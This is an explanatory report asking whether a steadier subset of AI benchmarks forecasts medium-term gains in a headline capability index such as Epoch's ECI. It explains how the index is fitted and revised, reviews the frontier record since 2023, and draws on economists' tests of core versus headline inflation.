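# Predicting AI capability gains from a stable subset of benchmarks

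## The question, and what headline, core and horizon mean

An AI benchmark is a standard test made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, bugs to fix in real software, or mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. Developers run each new model (a trained AI system, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) on dozens of benchmarks and publish the scores. Because so many scores are hard to follow, research groups combine them into a single index of AI capability, and many people now judge the pace of AI progress by how fast such an index rises.

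Last year's rise in an index of this kind is a natural starting point for predicting next year's. Some of the benchmarks in the index rise steadily, while others stay flat for a year and then jump, and a jump may or may not help predict the following year. The question is whether a smaller, steadier subset of the benchmarks predicts the index's later rise better than the index's own past does.

### From one test to an index

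Most scores are plain averages. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, use the letter Y for the correctness of a model's answer to one question, so that on a benchmark of n questions

score = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ) / n.

A model that answers 140 of 200 questions correctly scores 70%, but the score depends on more than the model. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, lists the other factors: the benchmark and its version, the way of prompting the model, the computing budget, the judge that marks the answers, and the date. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites earlier work in which repeated runs of the same test differed by one to three points, and a change of harness (the software that gives the model its tasks and collects the answers) moved a score by more than five. A three-point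 gain from one model to the next can therefore occur without any improvement in capability.

A benchmark also stops separating the best models once they get nearly everything right, which is called saturation. A test so hard that every model fails it doesn't separate them either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. The first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was far more capable. The much later o1 and o3 would both probably ace WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Scores distinguish models only between these extremes. That range can be narrower than 0 to 100%, because faulty questions put a perfect score out of reach and blind guessing on four-option questions already earns 25%.

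Benchmarks saturate at different times. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares the five best models on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Their scores were within 1.3 points of one another on that test but still differed by 9.1 points on GPQA, a set of science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, says in *Interpreting ECI* (the ECI is its index) that a benchmark usually lasts one to three years. *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI, reports that tests meant to stay hard for years saturate in months. On Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to be difficult for AI, the leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year.

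An index gets round this by using overlap between tests. A harder test comes into range while an easier one is saturating, and models that took both link the two scales. Ho and colleagues linked 38 benchmarks and 179 models this way, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same approach. A statistical fit gives each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests.

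Summarizing benchmarks with one number makes sense only if they broadly agree about which models are better, and on the whole they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. Why they agree is less clear. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. Models may have an underlying general ability, or companies may work on every domain separately before each release, so that all the scores rise together. The difference matters to forecasters because, if the second explanation is right, a subset of benchmarks could lose its predictive value as soon as companies shift their effort elsewhere.

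### The question in miniature

In an invented example, an index is the plain average of the best available model's scores on ten benchmarks. For simplicity, at each date a single model leads on all ten. On 1 January the best model averages 50, up from 38 a year earlier, so the index has risen by 12 points. Six of the benchmarks rose steadily, by an average of 8 points, while the other four moved erratically and rose by an average of 18 ((6 × 8 + 4 × 18) / 10 = 12). The question is where the index will stand next 1 January.

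A forecaster who goes by the index will answer 62. Another, who believes that the four jumps were a one-off and that the six steadier tests show the lasting pace, will answer 58. If the index comes in at 59, the first forecaster has missed by three points and the second by one. If it comes in at 64, the four jumps were an early sign of faster progress everywhere, and the second forecaster ignored the most useful information available. One year cannot settle which approach is better, so comparing them takes many pairs of forecasts made from many starting dates.

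The index of all ten is the **headline measure**, the broad measure whose rise the forecaster wants to predict. The six steadier tests are the **core set**, a subset of benchmarks chosen in the belief that its movements reflect lasting progress. The other four are volatile, meaning their gains vary widely from one period to the next compared with those of the rest. Steadiness alone is a poor reason to put a benchmark in the core set, because the steadiest benchmarks are saturated ones, whose scores have no room left to rise.

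"Headline" and "core" are terms from inflation statistics. Headline inflation is the change in the price of a whole basket of goods and services. Core inflation leaves out items whose prices are volatile, usually food and energy, and economists have extensively tested whether it helps predict headline inflation. The two can move in opposite directions. The Econbrowser blog post *Instantaneous Inflation* (2025) charts six headline series and six core series under the summary "Headline up, core down." Economists have no single method for calculating core inflation, as the six core series show.

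A **gain** is the change in a measure over a stated period, as distinct from its level. In the example, the level is 50 and the gain is 12. The distinction matters because a subset of benchmarks can get one right and the other badly wrong. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) presents a price index for AI services that uses benchmark scores to adjust for quality, and reports the effect of dropping six doubtful benchmarks. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the part of the index that reflects improving capability shrank to 52% of its former value under one treatment and 47% under another.

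A gain in the index is also not the same as a gain in ability. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in cleverness as the step from 85 to 100. A forecast of the index therefore doesn't establish how much ability will increase.

The **frontier record** is the best value of a measure reached by any model released up to a given date. Unlike a price, a record on a fixed scale never falls, so a year in which no new model beats it shows a gain of zero. The headline and core records may belong to different models, although the invented case assumed for simplicity that they don't.

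The **forecast origin** is the date at which someone makes a forecast, and no later data may enter it. The **horizon** is the time between the origin and the date predicted. With H(t) for the headline record at origin t, and h for the horizon, the quantity to predict is

H(t + h) − H(t).

The working definition of medium-term in this report is a horizon of 6 to 24 months. Over a much shorter period, a single model release can decide the result. If benchmarks last one to three years, scores on much of any core set may have stopped changing over a much longer period.

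**In-sample fit** is how well a relationship describes the data used to estimate it. An **out-of-sample test** checks predictions against data not used to make them, and it is time-ordered if those data are also later. A relationship can fit much better in sample than it predicts out of sample. For example, there are 210 ways to pick six benchmarks out of ten, and a forecaster who tries them all will find a set that fits last year's gain very well, whether or not it can predict later gains.

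### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Plenty of research claims to predict performance from a subset of tests, and most of it has nothing to do with the future.

One task is to shorten a test. Running every question on every model is expensive, so researchers estimate a model's full score today from fewer questions. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on this and related ways to reduce the expense of testing, and reports that on several widely used benchmarks fewer than 20% of the questions give results close to the full set. A common method uses the answers of earlier models to pick the most informative questions and to learn how results on those translate into a full score. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) summarize their view of this approach in their title, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. The method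 works well on models similar to the earlier ones. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) reports that *tinyBenchmarks*, after calibration on 319 existing models, came within 2% of the full score on average. When the new model is much stronger than the earlier ones, Ling and colleagues note, the advantage of careful selection may shrink until random questions do about as well. They list transfer to newer models among the field's open problems.

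Another task is to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the table, and built a predictor for the rest. Using only five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), they recovered the known scores with a median error of 3.93 points, counting the error on the five given scores as zero. The five closely resemble a core set, but they were chosen on the same table of scores used to measure the error, and the paper calls them a recommendation for one snapshot and "not a permanent benchmark list".

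In their stricter, time-ordered test, they revealed five scores for each of 27 models and predicted the others using only those five and the scores of models released earlier. The median error was 4.83 points. This supports the method, but they drew the five scores at random, so the chosen five benchmarks remain untested on later models. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) describes a similar test that hides a tenth of the models at a time and reveals between one and fifteen scores for each. That test is out-of-sample but not time-ordered, because it uses newer models to help predict older ones.

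How much accuracy a single index loses in this task depends on the prediction method. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) predicted held-out scores on the four economic benchmarks among the twelve in its data. Using several factors was more accurate than using one general index when the prediction formula was linear, but less accurate with tree-based methods.

All of this work concerns models that already exist. Somebody has run each model on at least a few questions or benchmarks, and those results already indicate how good it is. The remaining task, predicting the future rise of the index, is the only one of the three that answers the question, but a forecaster on 1 January has no such results for the models of the coming December. This task also has far less data. A table of 84 models gives a scorecard study 84 cases, while four years of an index contain only four separate twelve-month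 gains.

Shortened tests and completed scorecards provide indirect evidence about how much benchmarks have in common and how quickly a good selection becomes outdated. But success at reproducing full results can count against a core set. If the six steady benchmarks reproduced the headline measure perfectly at every date, the two forecasters in the example would always have the same information, and the core set would add nothing. To be useful, the core set must sometimes differ from the headline measure, and the headline measure must later move toward it.

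### How much direct evidence exists

A direct test would go back to a series of past dates, choose a core set of benchmarks at each using only the data available then, predict the headline gain over the next 6 to 24 months, and compare the errors with those of a forecast from the headline measure alone. Searches up to October 2026 found no published study that does this with AI data, and no one who applies inflation economists' distinction between core and headline to AI benchmarks.

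The closest economic proposal is a Marginal Revolution blog post, *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress* (2025), which suggests weighting progress by what people use AI for, such as legal questions, homework and recipes, measured by time spent or willingness to pay. Its author expects such an index to show faster past progress than the hard benchmarks do, but slower future progress, because many everyday answers are already about as good as they can get. The prediction is interesting, but the post contains no data, and its basket weights tasks by use rather than selecting them for steadiness, as a core set does. *The Price of Intelligence* has data, but it covers what AI services cost.

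Two forecasting studies come closer. Ho and colleagues drew a straight line through their frontier record as of September 2024, and it slightly underestimated the frontier over the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult starting date, just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. However, they used only that one date and fitted the line to the full index. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared forecasting methods on past data from six benchmarks and then used the one they judged best to forecast three others, but they predicted each benchmark separately. Neither study compares a core set of benchmarks with the whole index.

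## How overall AI capability is measured

The main headline measure here is the ECI, which covers dozens of benchmarks and has a published record back to 2023. Ho and colleagues set out the method behind it. Since a benchmark separates models only between its two extremes, they describe the score of model m on benchmark b with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, written σ, that is flat at both ends and nearly straight in the middle:

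score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α_b, determines how quickly scores change around that point. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a narrow range of capability. A mix of easy and hard questions makes the slope shallow.

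Epoch AI gives the values for two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's present scale. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with a capability of 150, the expected score on ARC-AGI is

σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.966) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)) ≈ 0.72,

or 72%. On WeirdML the same model should score 59%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

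In practice, a model's capability is unknown and has to be estimated from its benchmark scores. Near the middle of the range, a difference of three percentage points corresponds to about 0.6 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 1.5 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI, which has the steeper curve, therefore gives a more precise estimate of a model's capability, provided that the capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. ARC-AGI loses this precision near the top of its curve, where the step from 95% to 98% corresponds to 4.5 ECI points, although a difference in score that small may be noise.

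### Fitting the whole table at once

The difficulties and slopes aren't known beforehand either, so Ho and colleagues had to estimate 255 unknowns (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes) from their 1,324 scores. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent setup, and others from outside sources whose setups vary. The researchers left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such a model does little to link the benchmarks.

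The parameters were estimated by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted scores. Regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, was added with a strength of 0.1. Without such a penalty, a model with a perfect score on every test it took would have no finite best estimate of capability, since a higher value would always fit slightly better.

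The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 7 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences C_m − D_b unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every slope is doubled and every capability and difficulty is halved. To set the scale, Ho and colleagues used the WinoGrande benchmark as an anchor, fixing its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (at its high setting) has 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5.

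The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't automatically rate newer models higher. The fit reproduces the scores fairly well, with an average R² (the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for) of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

The choice of benchmarks implicitly weights the results, even though no one sets the weights by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions or answers. They also think their collection leans toward mathematics and reasoning. The fit probably overestimates how hard a new benchmark is, because few models do well on it at first and most of its scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

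### The published scale and its revisions

Epoch AI converts these raw values to a more convenient scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. One raw unit equals roughly 24 points. Epoch AI has kept these two reference values since the index launched but warns that it may revisit them. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 15% more capable than one at 130.

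The index's calculation has changed more than its scale. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI assigned the 150 points to GPT-5 at its medium setting, because the index then rated each setting of a model separately. According to the news site Aigazine, Epoch AI later moved to one score per model, based on the model's best result across settings. The published scores are consistent with this. Epoch AI once listed GPT-5 mini at its medium setting at 142.0, while the September 2026 list has a single entry for GPT-5 mini, at 145.9. Other changes in the data may account for part of the difference.

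In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each unknown and attaches probabilities to them. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to justify its uncertainty estimates better and to compare models directly. For example, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

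The logistic formula is the same as before, but the treatment of noise is different. Least squares treated a miss of three percentage points alike everywhere on the curve. The new method, as Epoch AI describes it, gives each benchmark its own noise level, s, and expects a standard deviation of

2s √(μ(1 − μ))

around an expected score of μ. If s is 0.10, a typical miss is 10 percentage points where the expected score is 50% but only 2.8 where it is 98%. Small differences near the top therefore count for more than they used to.

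The new method replaces the WinoGrande anchor by requiring the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of one. It then converts the results so that the two reference models score exactly 130 and 150. Those two scores have no uncertainty by construction, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. To be included, a model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, whereas previously four scores of any size were enough.

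Bogaart and colleagues report that the switch moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Within days, Tim H (2026) raised a more specific complaint in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The new method describes noisy scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces those scores with 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of cut-off could matter because, on ARC-AGI alone, the formula converts a score of 99.9% to a capability of 178 and a score of 99% to 167. A model's other scores will pull the estimate back toward them, so the effect on the index must be smaller than these 11 points. But a frontier record depends entirely on the strongest models, which have the most scores of 100%.

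Each new batch of results leads to a new fit, which can shift the values of old models even when the method stays the same. Testing a forecast from September 2024 on today's ECI therefore relies on benchmark difficulties that Epoch AI estimated partly from models released in 2026. A **data vintage** is the version of a dataset as it stood on a given date. A strict test would use the vintage available at the forecast origin.

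### The frontier since 2023

The following values show the frontier record over time. Those up to June 2026 come from data Epoch AI took on 1 September 2026, before the method changed, and the last comes from Bogaart and colleagues.

| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
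| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to this history. One covers ten record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises by 6 points a year. The other covers thirteen record-setting reasoning models, starting with o1-mini in September 2024, and rises by 14 points a year. The two periods overlap, and GPT-4.5 was about five points below the overall record when it came out.

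The arrival of reasoning models also brought a jump. In mid-September 2024 the slower line stood at 132.6 and the faster one began at 137.3, so the frontier moved up by nearly five points at once in addition to rising faster afterwards. (How firmly the data date a break in the trend is a question for the section on forecast horizons.)

Gains over fixed periods are less regular than the lines. In the years ending on 9 November 2024, 2025 and 2026, the record rose by about 10, 14 and 24 points. The 24-point gain combines values from before and after the change of method, which could account for a point or so. It also depends on when models were released. Gemini 3 Pro raised the record to 153.1 on 18 November 2025, and if Google had released it ten days earlier, the gain for the latest year would have been 21 points.

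Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored well above the trend for reasoning models. Extending that trend gives 168 for the week of the release, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, was much closer to the trend. Bogaart and colleagues say AI may now be speeding up AI research, but they stress that the new score is a single data point.

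The scores are also uncertain. Before the change of method, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8 and GPT-4 one from 120.8 to 130.1. The narrower interval, 6.5 points wide, is nearly as large as the seven points the frontier gains in six months on the faster trend. A good forecast for the short end of the medium term can therefore look wrong because of measurement error alone.

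### Other headline measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability in units of time. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same set, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β (log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and β is the slope. This is the ECI formula with the logarithm of the human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon gives no direct weight to the science questions and competition mathematics that feed into the ECI. Unlike the ECI, it comes from one suite that every model takes in full. Its weakness is at the top, where METR has few tasks long enough to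 measure the best recent models precisely.

The two measures still agree closely, though this agreement, too, concerns only existing models. Ho and colleagues took the models with time horizons published by METR, fitted a line from raw capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of them, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 when they used one benchmark at a time. Epoch AI says that when the ECI launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

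The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that compares AI models, is a weighted average of benchmark scores. The company explicitly chooses how much each benchmark counts, whereas in the ECI this is determined by the fit. A ten-percentage-point gain on one benchmark raises the average by the same amount whether the score went from 40% to 50% or from 88% to 98%. On the ECI's curve for ARC-AGI, the first gain corresponds to about two points of capability and the second to about nine. Because the average cannot rise much further once its benchmarks saturate, the company has to replace them from time to time and issue a new version of the index.

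The ECI method also works on other collections of benchmarks. Anthropic calculates its own version with internal benchmarks added, as AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, each built from a subset of the benchmarks in the general index. These indices share the general index's scale, so a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. A forecaster could build a core index in the same way and compare its gains directly with gains on the general index. The main constraint would be data, since each benchmark in the core set needs scores from enough of the same models as the others.

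### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Epoch AI describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The usual objection is that this equality comes from the formula and cannot be confirmed from the scores.

A little algebra makes the point. Let K = e^C and L = e^D, so that K is another measure of capability and L another measure of difficulty. The ECI formula then becomes

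score = K^α / (K^α + L^α).

C and K predict the same scores, so no benchmark result can be evidence for one over the other. But when C rises linearly, K grows exponentially, so the same progress can look steady or accelerating depending on which is plotted.

The time horizon has this problem in practice. METR estimates it at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that upgrade added more than all previous AI progress combined. On the ECI, the same upgrade accounted for five of the 29 points gained since GPT-4.

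The ECI's steps can be considered equal in the sense that each additional point multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark (the expected score divided by the expected shortfall from 100%) by the same factor, wherever the model started. The factor is about 1.23 on ARC-AGI and 1.08 on WeirdML. This defines the unit only in terms of answering benchmark questions, and only if the same S-shaped curve describes every benchmark. There is no strong reason why chess puzzles, science questions and software repair should all follow that curve. A different curve could fit about as well and would change the spacing between models while largely preserving their order.

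A second worry is that the mix of tests has changed. Many of the benchmarks added since 2024 involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Some of the increase from 6 to 14 points a year may therefore reflect a shift in what the index measures. It is hard to say how much, because developers and benchmark designers respond to each other.

People can still forecast the index, whatever a point on it means, because they can check their predictions against the score Epoch AI publishes next year. They already bet on it in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a prediction market that pays out according to the highest score Epoch AI reports at the end of the year. In a snapshot of the market, the range from 170 to 175 had the highest probability, at 28%. If Epoch AI changes its method, the market uses the latest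 official scores, but the person who settles it may adjust them if their meaning has changed.

The choice of scale can still affect which forecast is judged more accurate. In the invented example, one forecaster predicted 62 and the other 58. If the index comes in at 60, they tie. But if the judge first converts the points to a scale that doubles every five points, as the time horizon roughly does with the ECI, the higher forecast is 32% too high and the lower one 24% too low, so the lower one wins. If both forecasts had been too high or both too low, the closer one would have stayed closer on any scale that preserves order. A comparison of core and headline forecasts will contain cases of both kinds, so the judge has to choose the scale before the results are known.

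## How economists tested whether core inflation predicts total inflation

The United States has two main measures of consumer prices. The consumer price index (CPI) tracks what urban households pay out of pocket. The price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE) also covers spending on households' behalf, such as medical care under government programs. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses the PCE index for its inflation target. The yearly rise in either index is called headline, or total, inflation. Some price changes move total inflation for a few months and then reverse, so economists have spent decades looking for a core measure that better indicates where total inflation is heading.

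### Fixed exclusions, trimmed means and medians

Money and Banking's *Measuring Inflation* explains that analysts left food and energy out of core inflation because they considered swings in these prices short-lived and so no guide to the medium-term trend. Energy fits that description. Crone, Khettry and colleagues (2011) calculated in *Core Measures of Inflation as Predictors of Total Inflation* that energy prices varied more than ten times as much from month to month as the whole CPI between 1987 and 2010.

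The case for dropping food is weaker. Food prices varied less than the CPI over the same period, and leaving out energy alone produced a steadier index than leaving out both. Dropping food also removes a large share of the basket. The Congressional Research Service's *Inflation* puts food and beverages at 15% of the CPI basket in 2006 and energy at another 9%.

A different approach is to leave out whatever moved most that month. The following invented basket has five items.

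| Item | Share of spending | Price change |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 40% | +3% |
| Restaurant meals | 20% | +4% |
| Clothing | 15% | −2% |
| Groceries | 15% | +2% |
| Petrol | 10% | +30% |

Headline inflation is 5.0%, and petrol contributes three of those five percentage points. Excluding food and energy leaves rent and clothing, which have a weighted average price change of 1.6%. A trimmed mean ranks the items by price change and cuts a set share of spending from each end. Cutting 15% from each end removes clothing, petrol and a quarter of the restaurant meals, and the rest averages 3.0%. The weighted median is the price change at the halfway point of spending in the same ranking. Here that point falls within rent, so the median is also 3%.

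*Measuring Core Inflation* (Bryan and Cecchetti, 1994) gave a reason to prefer the middle of the ranking. Firms set prices in line with the inflation they expect, and changing them again costs money, so only firms that suffer a large shock do it. If large increases outnumber large cuts in a month, the average jumps, while most prices still rise at the expected rate. Bryan and Cecchetti also found that restaurant meals were the median item in nearly 10% of months, almost twice as often as chance would suggest. A core measure that excludes all food therefore discards one of the most typical prices in the index.

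Fixed exclusions can be finer than two broad categories. Lalliard and Robert (2023), in *Un nouvel indicateur possible pour mesurer l'inflation sous-jacente*, present a core index for the euro area that permanently excludes the individual items with the most volatile price histories. Of these methods, this is the most similar to choosing a core set of benchmarks for their steadiness.

### The gap regression

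To test any of these measures, let G(t) be the headline gain over the year up to the forecast origin t, and K(t) the core gain over the same year. G(t + h) is the headline gain from t to t + h, as an annual rate. The general linear forecast from the two present gains is

G(t + h) = a + bK(t) + cG(t) + e,

where a, b and c are numbers that the economist estimates from past data, and e is the part that the forecast misses. Suppose that core and headline inflation are both 3%. If the forecast should then also be 3%, and likewise at any other common rate, a must be zero and b and c must add up to one. Keeping the constant a, in case headline drifts up or down over time, but replacing c with 1 − b and subtracting G(t) from both sides gives the **gap regression**:

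G(t + h) − G(t) = a + b[K(t) − G(t)] + e.

The left side is the later change in the headline gain, and the square brackets contain the current gap between core and headline. If a = 0 and b = 1, headline moves to core on average, and the best forecast is K(t). If b = 0, the gap does not help predict the change in headline. Values of b between 0 and 1 give a forecast that is a weighted average of the current headline and core gains. In the invented index of ten benchmarks, where headline had gained 12 points and the core set 8, b = 0 gives the first forecaster's prediction of 62, and b = 1 gives the second forecaster's prediction of 58.

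Recent American figures provide a worked case. Money and Banking's *How Should the Fed Measure Inflation?* reports that over the 12 months to May 2026, headline PCE inflation was 4.1% and inflation without food and energy was 3.4%. The gap is 3.4 − 4.1 = −0.7 points. With a = 0, the forecast for the following year is

- 4.1% if b = 0,
- 4.1 + 0.5 × (−0.7) = 3.75% if b = 0.5,
- 3.4% if b = 1.

A value of b = 0 is ambiguous, however. Core and headline may simply stay apart, or core may catch up with headline because expensive energy gradually raises the price of everything else. The reverse regression distinguishes the two cases:

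K(t + h) − K(t) = m + d[K(t) − G(t)] + u,

where m is a constant and u is the error. If d = 0, core doesn't respond to the gap. If d is negative, core moves toward headline. With m = 0 and d = −0.5, core inflation in the example would rise by 0.35 points to 3.75%, so with b = 0.5 the two would meet halfway. With b = 0 and d = −1, core would rise to 4.1%, and the volatile prices would have been an early sign of what was coming.

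A value of b near 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose headline inflation varies at random around 2%, with no connection between one year and the next, and the core measure is always 2%. After a year at 5%, headline will fall by three points on average, and after a year at 1% it will rise by one. The regression will give a = 0 and b = 1, even though the core measure contains no information. A forecaster could have predicted this return to the average from past headline inflation alone. A fair test therefore compares core with a regression on past headline inflation that has its own constant and slope, which allows for the return to the average.

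### Forecasts tested on later data

Bryan and Cecchetti used 36 components of the CPI from February 1967 to December 1992. They fitted regressions to data up to December 1979 and used them to forecast average CPI inflation over the next one to five years, starting in January 1980. The only predictor in each regression was the past year's inflation by one measure. They fixed the constant at zero, and most slopes were close to one, so in effect they compared forecasts with b = 0 and b = 1.

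Crone and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They fitted each regression to a window of 101 months, made a forecast, moved the window forward a month and repeated the process. The first window ended in December 1995, and the last outcomes date from October 2010. Their baseline was a regression on past headline inflation with a free constant and slope.

The table gives root mean square errors in percentage points. Each is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count heavily. The 1980–92 rows come from Bryan and Cecchetti, and the others come from Crone and colleagues.

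| Forecast | Predictor | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPI, 1980–92 | Headline | – | 2.25 | 2.72 | 3.07 |
| | Without food and energy | – | 2.58 | 3.02 | 3.41 |
| | Weighted median | – | 2.08 | 2.48 | 2.80 |
| | Trimmed mean | – | 2.21 | 2.62 | 2.99 |
| CPI, 1996–2010 | Headline | 2.06 | 1.52 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| | Without food and energy | 1.97 | 1.36 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
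| | Weighted median | 2.06 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| | Trimmed mean | 2.19 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| PCE, 1996–2010 | Headline | 1.54 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| | Without food and energy | 1.57 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| | Trimmed mean | 1.57 | 1.16 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

In the earlier period, leaving out food and energy made the forecasts worse at every horizon, while using the median improved them. None of the forecasts was good. Actual two-year inflation had a standard deviation of 1.52 points, so always forecasting the period's average would have produced a smaller error than the median's 2.48, although nobody in 1979 could have known that average. Bryan and Cecchetti also tested the simple rule that future inflation will equal the past year's, using their whole sample. Under this rule, headline inflation did best at 12 months, with an error of 2.17 against 2.30 for the median, but the median did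 better from 24 months onward.

In the later period, the CPI without food and energy predicted total inflation better than the headline CPI did. Its error was 5% smaller at six months, 14% at 24 months and 18% at 36. But only the 24-month improvement was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level, meaning a difference this large would occur less than one time in ten if the two methods were equally accurate. Fifteen years of data contain just five separate three-year periods, so even an 18% improvement is hard to tell from luck. For the PCE, leaving out food and energy gave no improvement until 36 months, and that improvement wasn't significant.

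Crone and colleagues tested 14 alternative models across both indices, comparing each with its baseline at four horizons. Of the 56 comparisons, five significantly favored the alternative and four favored the baseline. Chance alone would produce five or six significant results at the 10% level, though the comparisons overlap too much for an exact calculation. The CPI result also didn't hold in older data from 1976 to 1986, when the core measures were never significantly more accurate than headline inflation and in several cases were significantly less accurate.

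Their CPI result resembles an earlier one by Alan Blinder and Ricardo Reis, who found in 2005 that core CPI inflation predicted later headline CPI inflation better than headline inflation did. Crone and colleagues point out that the earlier study covered only one core measure and included no significance tests.

### In-sample results and simple rivals

In-sample fit was a poor guide to these results. Crone and colleagues summarize a 2001 study in which Todd Clark measured how well several core measures fitted CPI inflation over the following 12 months. In data from 1985 to 2000, the CPI without food and energy had the weakest fit. But it had the lowest out-of-sample error in Crone and colleagues' own 12-month test. A forecaster who chose a measure by its past fit would have rejected it, though the reversal may be partly because the two studies cover different years.

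Adding predictors caused a similar problem. In sample, a regression on both core and headline inflation fits at least as well as a regression on either alone. But Crone and colleagues found that, out of sample, using both gave larger errors than using core alone at every horizon for the CPI, because the errors in estimating the extra coefficient outweighed its benefit to the forecast.

The results for France were similar. Le Bihan and Sédillot (1999) considered four indicators: inflation without food and energy, a trimmed measure, and two measures based on time-series models. *Do core inflation measures help forecast inflation?* (Le Bihan and Sédillot, 2000) reported that most of the indicators passed a Granger test, which checks whether an indicator's past values help predict headline inflation once headline's own past values are taken into account. The out-of-sample results were less convincing,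 though they gave some support to trimmed means.

How well a core measure seems to predict inflation also depends on the forecast it is compared with. Crone and colleagues tested a forecast that headline inflation would stay at its rate for the past year. This no-change forecast did significantly worse than their baseline and every core model at every horizon, so beating it is only weak evidence that a core measure predicts well.

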